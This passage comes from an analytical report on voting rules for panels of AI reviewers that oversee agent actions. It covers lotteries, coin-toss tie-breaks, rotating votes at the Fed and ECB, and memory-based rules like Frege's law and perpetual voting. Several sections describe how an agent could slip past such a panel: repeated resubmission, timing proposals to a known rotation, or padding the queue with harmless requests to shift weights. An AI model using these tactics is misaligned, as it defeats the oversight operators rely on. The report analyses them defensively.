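A lottery also gives agents a reason to resubmit rejected proposals. A dangerous proposal that fools only one of nine reviewers never passes under simple majority, but by lot it has a 1/9 chance of passing, or about a 30% chance of passing at least once if an agent can submit it three times (own calculation). Saunders says defeated groups might reintroduce a policy immediately, hoping for better luck, and suggests protecting each decision from challenge for a set period.

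Another of Saunders's safeguards is to ignore any option with less than about 10% of the vote. On a panel of nine, a single vote is 11%, so the operator would have to require two votes for the rule to have any effect. That would stop the attack, but a reviewer who always disagrees with the other eight would again have no influence.

### Whether an equal chance is equal influence

Influence is defined here as a probability, so reviewers with an equal chance of deciding have equal influence. After the draw, however, one reviewer has decided alone and the other votes have had no effect. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts matters for equality. Jakobi (2019) argues in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* that an equal chance of selection by lot is as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote.

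Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, replies that fairness calls for a lottery only when people have equal claims to something that they cannot share equally. Nobody has a claim to decide alone what everyone else must do, so a lottery would have nothing to distribute. Umbers also questions whether persistent minorities lack influence under majority rule. Their votes have the same weight as everyone else's, so their complaint may instead be that they do not get what they want. This returns to Abizadeh's dispute with Ingham and Kolodny over whether a voter who always loses lacks power.

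Umbers's other objection is that the person whose vote is drawn has power over everyone else, and choosing this person at random does not make the relationship equal. Umbers imagines a society that each day picks one person at random to be another's slave for the day. Each enslavement is brief and the selection is impartial, but the arrangement is still objectionable.

The comparison to a master and slave is weaker than it looks. A master knows who the slave is and can give orders, but when people vote in Saunders's scheme, they do not know whose vote will count, so they cannot use their power to threaten or bargain with anyone. Umbers is still right that the others must live with a decision that depended on one person's will.

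Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, argues that political equality requires equal actual influence, not just an equal opportunity for it. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens in Australia had the right to vote in federal elections but, unlike other citizens, had no duty to enroll. Wodak holds that this exemption reduced their influence but not their opportunities. Choosing at random which citizens had a duty to vote would remove the racial discrimination, but those left out would still have a complaint about political inequality. By the same reasoning, giving everyone an equal chance in a draw would not excuse the unequal influence that results.

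Objections about citizens' standing matter less for a panel of AI models. But Umbers's observation that only the drawn voter's preference has any weight still matters, because the other eight reviewers may have noticed something the drawn one missed.

Saunders and Umbers also disagree about whether a lottery would encourage discussion. Under lottery voting, every additional supporter improves a side's chances, so even a side with a safe majority has a reason to persuade its opponents. Umbers answers that a single citizen's chance of deciding would still be tiny, so citizens would have little reason to become informed, and that extreme options would eventually win. A reviewer on a panel of nine has a much larger chance of deciding, one in nine, but a panel that makes thousands of decisions will often draw the vote of its worst member.

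### A coin toss for ties

A milder use of chance is to follow the majority and toss a coin only when the vote is tied. Saunders notes that the political scientist Robert Dahl and several other theorists suggest drawing lots to settle ties. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) defines a random voting rule as one that gives each pattern of votes a probability of approval. Majority rule with a coin toss fits this definition. It is anonymous (it treats all reviewers alike) and neutral (it treats approval and rejection alike), including on panels with an even number of reviewers. On those panels, no rule that always reaches a decision without using chance can be both.

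On a panel of four, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other three split two to one, which happens in six of the eight ways they can vote. The vote then decides between a three-one majority and a tie decided by lot, which changes the probability of approval by 1/2. Each reviewer's influence is therefore 6/8 × 1/2 = 3/8, the same as the average influence when a chair breaks ties (own calculation).

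The coin acts like an extra member who votes at random, so each reviewer has the same influence as on a panel with one more member. That influence is 1/2 on a panel of two and 35/128, or 0.273, on a panel of eight. Fixed neutral rules cannot give members equal influence at either size.

If the reviewers are equally good, breaking ties with a coin is also as accurate as letting a chair break them. Suppose four independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time. At least three are right with probability 0.819, and they tie with probability 0.154. The coin settles half of the ties correctly, so the panel is right with probability 0.896. A chair would also settle half of them correctly, because each member of a tied panel is as likely to be right as wrong (own calculation).

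However, if one reviewer is clearly the most accurate, giving that reviewer a casting vote works better than tossing a coin. Refusing ties works better if wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong refusals.

### Repairing a panel with two similar members

A lottery between two rules can also equalize real influence on the earlier panel of three, which no fixed monotone rule could do. On that panel, A and B agree 90% of the time and C votes independently, so simple majority gives A and B an influence of 0.5 each and C only 0.1.

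Suppose the operator follows C alone with probability q and the majority otherwise. A and B each have an influence of 0.5(1 − q), and C has 0.1(1 − q) + q. Setting these equal gives 0.4 = 1.4q, so q = 2/7. Each reviewer's influence is 0.5 × 5/7 = 5/14, or about 0.357 (own calculation).

If A and B agree at a rate a of at least 1/2, C's influence under simple majority is 1 − a. The same steps give

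q = (a − 1/2) / (a + 1/2),

and each reviewer then has an influence of 1/(2a + 1) (own calculation):

| How often A and B agree | Chance of following C alone | Influence of each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 1/6 | 0.417 |
| 90% | 2/7 | 0.357 |
| 100% | 1/3 | 0.333 |

When A and B always agree, the repaired rule gives the same probabilities as lottery voting, which draws one of the three votes at random. When A and B sometimes disagree, the repaired rule gives each reviewer more influence than the 1/3 they would have under lottery voting.

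The operator has to know a, the rate at which A and B agree, to set q. If A and B agreed on 90 of 100 recorded proposals, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, which puts q between 0.25 and 0.31. An error of that size matters little, but an update to one of the models can make influence more unequal. If the agreement rate falls to 70% and the operator keeps q at 2/7, C's influence rises to 0.5 while A and B stay at 0.357 (own calculation).

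The repair can also make verdicts much less accurate. Suppose half of all proposals deserve approval, A and B are each right 94.7% of the time with independent errors, and C guesses. A and B then agree 90% of the time because they are usually both right. The repair lowers the panel's accuracy from 94.7% to 81.9%.

Suppose instead that C is right 94.7% of the time, while A and B share a bias unrelated to the proposal's merits. The repair then raises accuracy from 54.5% to 66.0%. Both panels produce each pattern of votes equally often, so the operator cannot tell from the voting record alone whether the repair will raise or lower accuracy (own calculation).

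### Explaining and checking a draw

A refusal by lot is hard to justify to the person who made the proposal. If eight reviewers approve a proposal and one refuses, lottery voting refuses it one time in nine, and an identical proposal with identical votes may pass a minute later. One reviewer can also block a proposal under a unanimity rule, but the operator can then cite a policy that any objection is enough.

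The draw can also produce inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a task has two steps, such as deleting an old database and installing its replacement, and the panel splits five to four the same way on both. Separate draws would approve one step and refuse the other 49% of the time (2 × 5/9 × 4/9, own calculation). Saunders suggests holding a single vote on steps that only make sense together.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that people who dislike risk may reject a lottery that the group seldom repeats, because good and bad luck have no chance to even out. A review panel may draw thousands of votes, but someone with one important request gets only one draw.

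A draw is harder to check than a count. Anyone with the ballots can recount them, but *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions in an easily approached limit* (2025) warns that somebody could discard an unwelcome draw and draw again. Statistics would seldom expose the replacement. In 900 fair draws from a panel of nine, each reviewer would usually be drawn between about 82 and 118 times (own calculation), so a few replaced draws would not stand out.

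One remedy is to let the members generate the random number themselves. In *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023), each member submits a whole number along with a vote. The remainder after dividing the sum of these numbers by the number of members determines whose vote counts. With nine reviewers numbered 0 to 8, a sum of 40 leaves a remainder of 4, so reviewer 4 decides. The draw is fair if at least one member picks a number at random and nobody sees the others' numbers before choosing. But a member who can predict the other numbers can control the result.

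Saunders (2011), in *Combining Lotteries and Voting*, prefers to draw the deciding vote after everyone has voted, because people who know which voter will decide can bribe or threaten that voter. Similarly, an attacker who learns which AI reviewer will decide has to fool only that one. Drawing first takes less compute, since only one of the nine models has to run, but it leaves no record of what the other eight would have decided. An operator who sends each request to one randomly chosen model is in effect already using lottery voting.

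A fair draw equalizes the number of decisions each reviewer makes only in the long run. Over nine decisions, a given reviewer has a 35% chance of making none of them (own calculation), whereas a fixed rotation would give each reviewer exactly one.

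## Taking turns: rotating votes and central bank committees

If a fixed voting rule always reaches a decision and favors neither verdict, it can't give all four members of a panel equal influence, but taking turns can equalize their influence over several decisions. The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) both rotate votes among their members, and economists have studied how much members of the Fed's committee lose while they wait for a turn.

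### Four reviewers over four decisions

Suppose four reviewers decide by majority and take turns as chair, with the chair's side winning any two-two split. The chair has a Banzhaf index of 3/4 and each of the others has 1/4. Over four decisions each reviewer chairs once, so everyone's average influence is

(3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 4 = 3/8.

Alternatively, one reviewer can sit out each decision in turn while the other three decide by simple majority. A reviewer has an index of 1/2 when voting and votes in three out of four decisions, so its average index is again 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 (own calculation).

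The two schemes give each reviewer the same average influence at every approval rate. If each reviewer independently approves with probability p, the chair's influence is 3p(1 − p) and each other reviewer's is p(1 − p), so a reviewer's average over four decisions is 1.5p(1 − p). On a panel of three, each reviewer's influence is 2p(1 − p), and each sits on three of every four decisions, so the average is also 1.5p(1 − p). If every reviewer is right 80% of the time, both schemes are right 89.6% of the time. Resting one reviewer also uses a quarter less computation (own calculation).

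Rotation does not necessarily equalize real influence. Suppose A and B always vote alike, C and D vote independently, and everyone approves half of all proposals. Under either scheme, A and B then each have an average influence of 0.375, while C and D each have 0.25 (own calculation).

With a rotating chair, C has no influence when A or B chairs, because A and B always agree and together they win. When C or D chairs, C's influence is 1/2. If reviewers take turns resting instead, C's influence is 1/2 when A or B rests and zero when C or D rests. An operator who knows that A and B always agree can correct for this in the rotating-chair system by having C and D chair twice each, and A and B once each, in every six decisions. Everyone then has an influence of 1/3 (own calculation).

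### How the two central banks rotate votes

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, it has 12 voting members. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the president of the New York Fed always vote. The presidents of the other 11 regional banks share four votes, one for each of these groups:

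- Boston, Philadelphia and Richmond
- Cleveland and Chicago
- Atlanta, St. Louis and Dallas
- Minneapolis, Kansas City and San Francisco

Each turn lasts a year. Philadelphia, Cleveland, Dallas and Minneapolis vote in 2026, and Richmond, Chicago, Atlanta and San Francisco take over in 2027. Cleveland and Chicago vote every second year, and the other nine banks vote every third. New York once belonged to a rotating group too. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Come with me to the FOMC* explains that in practice New York's president always got the group's vote, because the city is a financial center and its bank carries out the committee's policy.

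The ECB's Governing Council has 27 members and 21 votes. Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026), in *A new member at the table*, describe how the votes changed when Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. The six members of the Executive Board always vote on monetary policy. The governors of the 21 national central banks share the other 15 votes, which rotate every month. The governors from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands share four of these votes, and the other 16 governors share 11.

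The inequality is deliberate. If all 21 governors took equal turns, each would vote in 15/21, or 71.4%, of months. Under the actual scheme, governors from the five largest countries vote in 80% of months and the others in 68.75% (own calculation). The ECB's rules divide the governors in this way to reflect the size of their countries' economies and financial sectors. Five of the 16 governors in the larger group sit out each month. (Baez Seara and Deyanova put the number at four, which was correct before Bulgaria joined.)

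The table combines these shares with a voting member's formal influence. We did the calculation ourselves, assuming that a proposal needs 7 of the 12 votes at the Fed and 11 of the 21 at the ECB.

| Members | Share of decisions with a vote | Average formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fed: governors and New York | 100% | 0.226 |
| Fed: Chicago and Cleveland | 50% | 0.113 |
| Fed: nine other banks | 33.3% | 0.075 |
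| ECB: Executive Board | 100% | 0.176 |
| ECB: five largest countries | 80% | 0.141 |
| ECB: 16 other countries | 68.75% | 0.121 |

The Fed's scheme is more unequal than the ECB's. A Fed governor has three times the average formal influence of the president of the Boston Fed, whereas the largest ratio at the ECB is about 1.5.

The ECB drops rotation for some financial matters, such as distributing its profits. Each governor's vote is then weighted by their central bank's share of the ECB's paid-in capital, and the Executive Board's votes have zero weight.

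### What members without a vote can achieve

Both committees let members without a vote attend meetings and speak. The ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014), an explainer updated in 2026, says that rotation has not changed how the council makes decisions, because the council usually decides by consensus. Baez Seara and Deyanova add that the chance to present arguments may be as important as the right to vote. Research on the Fed gives some reason to doubt this.

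In *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004) recorded the interest rate each member wanted at meetings from 1970 to 1978. They estimated that the chairman had 40% to 50% of the weight in the committee's decisions and found that other voting members also had an effect. *Let Me Vote!*, by Bosman, Maier and colleagues, quotes the paper's finding that presidents without a vote had "no appreciable influence over policy outcomes".

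Rotation also provides a natural experiment, because the schedule dates from 1942 and does not depend on current economic conditions. *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?* (Fos and Xu, 2024) uses it to study 472 decisions between 1969 and 2019. When inflation differed widely between districts, a one-standard-deviation rise in the voting districts' inflation predicted an increase of 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points in the Fed's target interest rate. Inflation in districts without a vote had no detectable effect. *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?* (Fos and Xu, 2025) finds the same pattern for unemployment.

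*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) reached a less clear-cut result from the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. It estimated how much the actual change in interest rates moved with the change each participant wanted. The figure was 0.82 for the chair, 0.42 for the other permanent voters, 0.39 for regional presidents with a vote and 0.34 for those without one. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

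Presidents without a vote had the same staff forecasts as everyone else, so they would often have wanted what the committee chose even if nobody had listened to them. The figure of 0.34 therefore does not mean that they moved the decision. Fos and Xu's evidence is stronger on this point because it compares the same districts with and without a vote. It also comes from meetings where the districts had most reason to disagree, and a vote should matter more at those meetings.

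The chair's figure should be read with similar caution. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* argues that the chair's proposals always pass because the chair designs them to pass, and that these proposals may not be the ones the chair would prefer.

Presidents could make up for a missing vote by arguing harder. *Voting right rotation, behavior of committee members and financial market reactions*, by Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser, found no sign of this in the presidents' public speeches or their contributions to meetings. But Fos and Xu cite related work they did with Tamburelli, which found that regional banks in districts with high inflation and no vote reduced their own emergency lending to commercial banks. A member who cannot affect the joint decision may therefore use whatever separate powers it has.

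Bosman and colleagues tested rotation in a laboratory, where they could control what each member wanted. Groups of five people chose among four options, each of which paid members different amounts. In some groups all five could veto a proposal, while in others only three could vote in any round, and each member voted in 60% of rounds. Members earned 11% more in rounds when they could vote. Voting members could also make proposals, but this explains little of the difference, because proposers earned only 2% more than other members in the groups where everyone voted.

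Equal turns spread this advantage evenly. Average earnings were also about 3% higher with rotation because smaller groups deadlocked less often. But members could have earned another 9% if they had always chosen the option with the highest total payoff. Instead, they used their turns to favor themselves, although each would lose when others did the same.

AI reviewers have no district to favor, so they may not face this temptation. But the panel's blind spots change as the votes rotate. If only one reviewer recognizes a certain kind of attack, the panel loses that protection whenever that reviewer has no vote. An operator could still let the nonvoting reviewer raise an objection, but evidence from the Fed suggests that the others might mostly ignore it.

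### When turns even out

Equal turns give equal influence only if the decisions are about equally important. Suppose the panel of four reviews three payments of $1,000 and one of $17,000, and the operator weights each reviewer's influence by the money at stake. The reviewer who chairs the large decision has an average influence of

(17 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4) / 20 = 0.675,

and each of the others has

(17 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4) / 20 = 0.275.

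If the reviewers take turns resting instead, the one who rests during the large decision has an average influence of only 0.075, and each of the others has 0.475 (own calculation). A separate rotation for large payments would help if there were enough such payments for every reviewer to take a turn resting. For a single large payment, tossing a coin after a tie treats all four reviewers alike.

The Fed's experience suggests that this problem can last for years. Fos and Xu estimate that the target rate would have been 0.36 percentage points higher between 2000 and 2005 if conditions in all 12 districts had counted equally. They find that such deviations do not cancel out over time and can take decades to correct. Year-long turns probably make this worse, since a district can have unusually high inflation in the years when it has no vote.

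Rotation also works badly if someone can time proposals to suit the schedule. Suppose an attacker has found wording that always gets A's approval, while each of the other three reviewers independently approves the harmful proposal 10% of the time. The chance of approval depends on A's turn (own calculation):

| Scheme | A's best turn for the attacker | A's other turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
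| Rotating chair | 27.1% (A chairs) | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| One reviewer rests | 19.0% (A votes) | 2.8% | 15.0% |

An attacker who cannot predict the turns succeeds 15% of the time against both a rotating chair and a panel whose members take turns resting. If the attacker can predict the turns, attacks succeed more often against the rotating chair, so the resting scheme is safer when an outsider might learn the schedule.

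Outsiders use published voting schedules. The Fed lists its voting banks up to 2029, and Fos and Xu found that yields on US government debt begin to reflect inflation in the voting districts about a week before a meeting. Central banks have good reason to be open about who votes, but a review panel has less need to reveal whose turn is next. The ECB starts its rotation at a random point in a list of countries and then follows a fixed order, so only the starting point is unpredictable. An operator could draw a new order for every four decisions and keep it secret. The agent should face the same chair when it resubmits a refused proposal. Otherwise, it can wait for a more favorable one.

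Finally, the membership has to stay the same until everyone has had a turn. If A and B chair the first two decisions and the operator then replaces D, A and B have had an average influence of 1/2, and C and D only 1/4 (own calculation). New members also change how often the others vote. Before Bulgaria joined the euro, 15 governors shared the 11 votes outside the five largest countries, so each voted in 73.3% of months. With Bulgaria, 16 governors share those votes and each votes in 68.75% of months (own calculation).

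Even when the membership stays the same, some members may get more turns than others in a given period. According to the ECB's monthly voting calendar, the governors from Spain and France voted in nine months of 2025, and those from Germany, Italy and the Netherlands voted in ten.

### When reviewers see earlier votes

Taking turns equalizes reviewers' influence across decisions, but the order of voting within one decision can make their influence unequal again. Reviewers who see earlier votes may follow them instead of judging the proposal for themselves.

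The economists Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000) that the order of voting need not matter if voters care only about the group's verdict. Suppose the first two of nine reviewers approve a proposal, and the third reviewer's own reading favors refusal. The third vote affects the verdict only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four of the remaining six reviewers refuse and two approve, so the other eight readings cancel out. The third reviewer should therefore ignore the early approvals and vote on its own reading.

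This reasoning shows that honest voting in sequence can be an equilibrium, meaning that no voter gains by departing from it, but other equilibria may exist. The reasoning also assumes that each voter thinks only about cases in which its own vote is decisive. An AI model is unlikely to do this when an operator asks only for its best judgment.

A reviewer that instead gives the answer it considers most likely to be right has good reason to follow others. Suppose nine reviewers each have a private reading that is right 80% of the time, and each knows how the earlier ones voted. If the first two agree, the third should join them even against its own reading, because two readings outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the third reviewer is in the position of the first. Economists call this an information cascade. The table compares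 the results with a secret vote, counting the effect of a reviewer's vote on later votes as part of its influence (own calculation):

| Quantity | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Panel accuracy | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| First reviewer's influence | 0.046 | 0.238 |
| Ninth reviewer's influence | 0.046 | 0.010 |

Rotating the order would give all nine reviewers the same average influence, but the panel would still make three times as many errors as it would with hidden votes. Hiding the votes would also equalize the reviewers' influence.

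### How much language models follow one another

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found that language models often follow one another. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 models answered questions alone and then answered again after being told that several other models unanimously preferred a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked for a fact without giving options.

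The pressure to follow earlier votes is weaker when those votes disagree. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave models seven peers and varied how many opposed the wrong answer. Large models followed the wrong answer 7.1% of the time when all seven peers supported it, and 1.3% when three opposed it. The smallest models still followed it 25.2% of the time when two peers opposed it, and the rate fell to 3.5% only when four did, a majority. A single early dissenter on a review panel may therefore keep a large model from following a wrong answer, but not a small one.

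*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model tested also conformed to its peers, though ten peers often had no more effect than five. The models conformed mostly when the suggested answer was close to their own, so AI reviewers may be most easily swayed on borderline proposals, where another careful opinion would be most useful.

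In these studies, the researchers supplied the peers' answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead let the models' own choices accumulate. Agents running on one of 13 models took turns recommending songs from a list of 48, based on titles and lyrics. Only some saw how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers repeated the process eight times for each way of showing the counts to see whether the same songs won.

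When agents saw the counts with the songs in random order, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's did in a similar experiment. When the songs were ranked by popularity, they moved about four times as far. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents then predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Reasoning models herded much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The experiment may overstate the risk for review panels, because songs are a matter of taste and the counts also influenced which lyrics the agents read.

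Speaking order matters in debates too. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) ran four-round debates between one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten combinations of models and about 800 questions. Only the first speaker's opening answer was independent. When the strong model spoke last, it won fewer disagreements and the group was less accurate than when it spoke first. Instructing the strong model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy.

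But the first speaker does not always have the advantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), agents with different preferences planned a trip together, and the group accepted proposals more often from the second and third speakers, who had already heard what others wanted, than from the first. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six orders of three agents and found that the first speaker shifted attitudes early on, but the effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. An operator therefore cannot correct for speaking order by applying a fixed penalty to one position.

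If the reviewers must see one another's arguments, changing the order in which the arguments appear is a reasonable precaution. The deliberation experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, presented the judges' arguments in one order in the first round and in reverse order in the second. But a yes-or-no vote seldom requires discussion. Even if an operator asks reviewers one at a time and stops once five of nine agree, to save the cost of the remaining calls, no reviewer needs to see the earlier votes.

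Hiding votes prevents reviewers from correcting one another. In the study of 23 models, instructions to resist the group made models reject correct peers as well as wrong ones. An operator who wants reviewers to correct one another can collect every vote in secret, show the reviewers one another's reasons, and then hold a second vote. The first votes record what each reviewer thought alone, so the operator can use them to check whether the discussion improves the verdicts.

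## Rules that remember who lost before

A fixed rotation gives every member a turn, regardless of how earlier votes went. A voting rule can instead give more weight to members who lost earlier votes. This would address the persistent minority's complaint, whether it is about power or only about losing. But most such rules were designed for people who want different things, whereas a review panel mostly has to decide whether an action is harmful.

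### Frege's election law

In a typescript probably written in 1918 and discovered in Jena, Germany, in 1998, the logician Gottlob Frege proposed a law under which each district elects one representative every five years and votes for defeated candidates are not lost. Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner (2019) formalized the proposal and tested its claims in *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege*.

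Under Frege's law, every candidate has a running score. Candidates add the votes they receive at each election to their scores, and the highest score wins. Before the next election, the incumbent gives up points equal to the average score of all candidates, rounded down. The losers keep everything they have saved. With 100 voters who always split 60 to 40 between A and B, the first ten elections go as follows (own calculation):

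| Election | A's score | B's score | Winner | Price of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | A | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | B | 75 |
| 3 | 130 | 45 | A | 87 |
| 4 | 103 | 85 | A | 94 |
| 5 | 69 | 125 | B | 97 |
| 6 | 129 | 68 | A | 98 |
| 7 | 91 | 108 | B | 99 |
| 8 | 151 | 49 | A | 100 |
| 9 | 111 | 89 | A | 100 |
| 10 | 71 | 129 | B | 100 |

A wins six times and B four times. From the eighth election onward, the price of winning stays at 100 (the number of voters), and the winners repeat in the order A, A, B, A, B.

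Frege asserted without proof that victories would be roughly proportional to support. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that if the number of voters is constant, the number of votes deducted from a winner's total settles at the number of voters, and each candidate's share of victories then approaches their average share of the votes.

When votes are constant, this can be shown by tracking one candidate's score. Suppose the number of points deducted from each winner has settled at n, and a candidate who gets v votes each time wins w of the next t elections. The candidate gains tv points and loses nw, so its score changes by tv − nw. Scores never fall below zero and always add up to n times the number of candidates, so this change stays within fixed limits however large t becomes. Dividing by nt shows that w/t approaches v/n.

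This can take a long time. In one of Frege's examples, with 1,000 voters and 25 candidates, the number of votes deducted from each winner settles only after 184 elections, or 920 years. Until then, early winners lose fewer votes than later ones. In one of Harrenstein and colleagues' examples, a candidate with half the votes wins eight of the first ten elections because the other half is divided among five rivals. The results may never become proportional if the electorate keeps growing. If it doubles at every election, a candidate with a third of the votes never wins, because the newest votes always outweigh the saved ones.

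Harrenstein and colleagues therefore propose adding up each candidate's shares of the vote instead of their votes, and subtracting 1 from a candidate's total after each win. With a constant 60-40 split, the winners are A, B, A, B, A, and then the pattern repeats (own calculation). No candidate ever wins more often than the sum of their vote shares, rounded up. With two or three candidates, none wins less often than that sum rounded down, but with four or more, a candidate can.

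The modified rule has a loophole. A recent winner with a negative score can withdraw in favor of a like-minded newcomer, who starts at zero. An operator who kept such scores for AI reviewers would have to transfer a model's score to any copy that replaced it.

### Perpetual voting

Frege's law keeps scores for candidates, so it needs the same candidates to stand repeatedly. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) describes rules that keep scores for voters instead, which also works when every decision is about something new. In its example, five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Majority rule would send them to a French restaurant every week, though it would be fairer to eat Indian food 40% of the time.

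In most perpetual voting rules, each voter has a weight and approves one or more options, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. The rules differ in how they update the weights. Under Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each decision, but those who approved the winning option then lose a total of n, split equally among them, where n is the number of voters. Voters whose weight is zero or below do not count until it rises above zero.

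Each of the three French supporters therefore loses 5/3 of weight after a French dinner, and each of the two Indian supporters loses 5/2 after an Indian one. Over five weeks, the French group has total weights of 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5, and the Indian group has 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0, so the dinners are French, Indian, French, Indian and French (own calculation). The modified Frege rule produces the same order. Lackner and Maly (2021) show in a second paper, *Perpetual Voting*, that the two rules always agree when each voter keeps approving the same single option.

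Lackner proposes three tests for such rules:

- Bounded dry spells: no voter goes unsatisfied for longer than some fixed number of decisions, which may depend only on the number of voters.
- Independence of unanimous decisions: adding a decision on which everyone agrees does not change the result of any other decision.
- Simple proportionality: if each of n voters always approves the same single option, then over n decisions each option wins as many times as it has supporters.

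The table combines results from Lackner and from Lackner and Maly:

| Rule | How it works | Dry spells | Unanimous decisions | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Every weight is always 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual PAV | Weight is 1/(wins + 1) | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Equality | Voters with the fewest wins take precedence | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Weight rises by 1 after a loss and returns to 1 after a win | Yes | No | No |
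| Perpetual Quota | Weight is a voter's fair share of wins so far, minus actual wins | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Each win costs 1, and supporters who have paid least so far choose and share the cost | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rotating dictator | Each voter decides alone in turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | Everyone gains 1, and the winners share a cost of n | Yes | Yes | Yes |

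Perpetual Consensus is the only rule that passes all three, but its limit on dry spells is weaker than some others. With nine voters, nobody loses more than 15 times in a row under Perpetual Reset or 16 times under Perpetual Phragmén. The limit Lackner proves for Perpetual Consensus grows with the square of the number of voters.

The test about unanimous decisions protects against padding the agenda. Suppose the five friends use Perpetual PAV and have just had a French dinner. The three French supporters now have a weight of 1/2 each, 1.5 in total, against 2 for the other two friends, so Indian food would win next. But if somebody first arranges two outings that everyone likes, the French supporters have three wins each and the others have two. The totals become 3/4 and 2/3, and French food wins again (own calculation). An AI agent could shift a review panel's weights in the same way by first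 sending it a few obviously harmless requests.

A rule can pass some of the tests and still be a bad rule. The rotating dictator passes two of the three, though only one voter's vote counts at each decision. Simple rules tend to do badly on the tests. Lackner and Maly prove that a rule can pass at most one of them if its weights depend only on each voter's number of wins, or only on each voter's number of losses.

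No rule can give every voter a fair share in every case. Suppose eight people vote on three yes-or-no questions, each with a different combination of answers. Whatever the group decides, one person has the opposite answer to all three questions and never wins. Yet half the group gives the same answer as that person each time, so a fair share would be one or two wins. Lackner extends this argument to any number of decisions.

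Rules with memory still divide wins more evenly than a lottery does over a short period. Lackner simulated 20 decisions by 20 voters split into groups of 14 and 6. A lottery that let voters narrow down the options in random order did worse than most of the rules with memory at giving voters their fair share and at equalizing their influence.

### Pretending to lose

A voter can exploit these rules by objecting to a decision that will go their way anyway, because the rule counts them as losing and gives them more weight later. Suppose three voters use Perpetual PAV and agree on the first two decisions, but voter 1 pretends to object both times. Voter 1 then has no recorded wins and a weight of 1, while the other two have a weight of 1/3 each. At the third decision, voter 1 can outvote the other two combined. If voter 1 had been honest, they would have lost by 2/3 to 1/3 (own calculation).

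Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, show that under several rules with memory, including Perpetual Phragmén, a false vote can benefit a voter only in later rounds. They know of no rule that both removes this incentive entirely and guarantees groups a meaningful share of wins. The closest they come is Serial Dictator, which is completely safe against false votes and gives groups their proportional share except for a constant shortfall that matters less as the number of decisions grows. It avoids manipulation much as a rotation does, because a voter who decides alone has no reason to misstate a preference.

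### How many losses are unavoidable

A limit on dry spells guarantees each voter only an occasional win. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) asked whether a rule can keep every voter's total number of losses low. If two voters never agree, one of them must lose at least half the time, so the answer depends on how often voters conflict. When each decision has two options, the conflict number is the largest number of decisions on which any one pair of voters has no option that both accept.

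If the conflict number is small compared with the number of decisions T, some rule keeps every voter's losses small compared with T. With two options and a constant conflict number, some rule keeps the worst-off voter's losses growing only about as fast as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the proof does not provide a practical one. A simpler rule multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor after each loss and chooses the option that adds least to the total weight. Its upper bound on losses grows as T^(2/3).

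No rule can do much better than √T. Suppose two groups of ten people make 100 decisions between X and Y. Each time, one member of the first group rejects X, one member of the second rejects Y, and everyone else accepts both. Each of the 100 possible pairs across the groups conflicts exactly once. One of the options, say X, must win at least 50 times, and each time a member of the first group loses. That group has only ten members, so at least one must lose five times or more.

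Majority voting can do far worse under the same low level of conflict. Suppose 201 people make 100 decisions, and each time two new people outvote the same person while everyone else accepts either option. No pair conflicts more than once, but the outvoted person loses all 100 times. Perpetual Equality also fails, because it can leave one of 100 voters with 50 losses.

These rules give good guarantees only when people can often accept either option. A reviewer who must approve or refuse accepts only one, so whenever two reviewers disagree, one of them loses. If they disagree on 6% of proposals, one of them must lose on at least 3% of all proposals, whatever the rule (own calculation).

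### Voters who are absent

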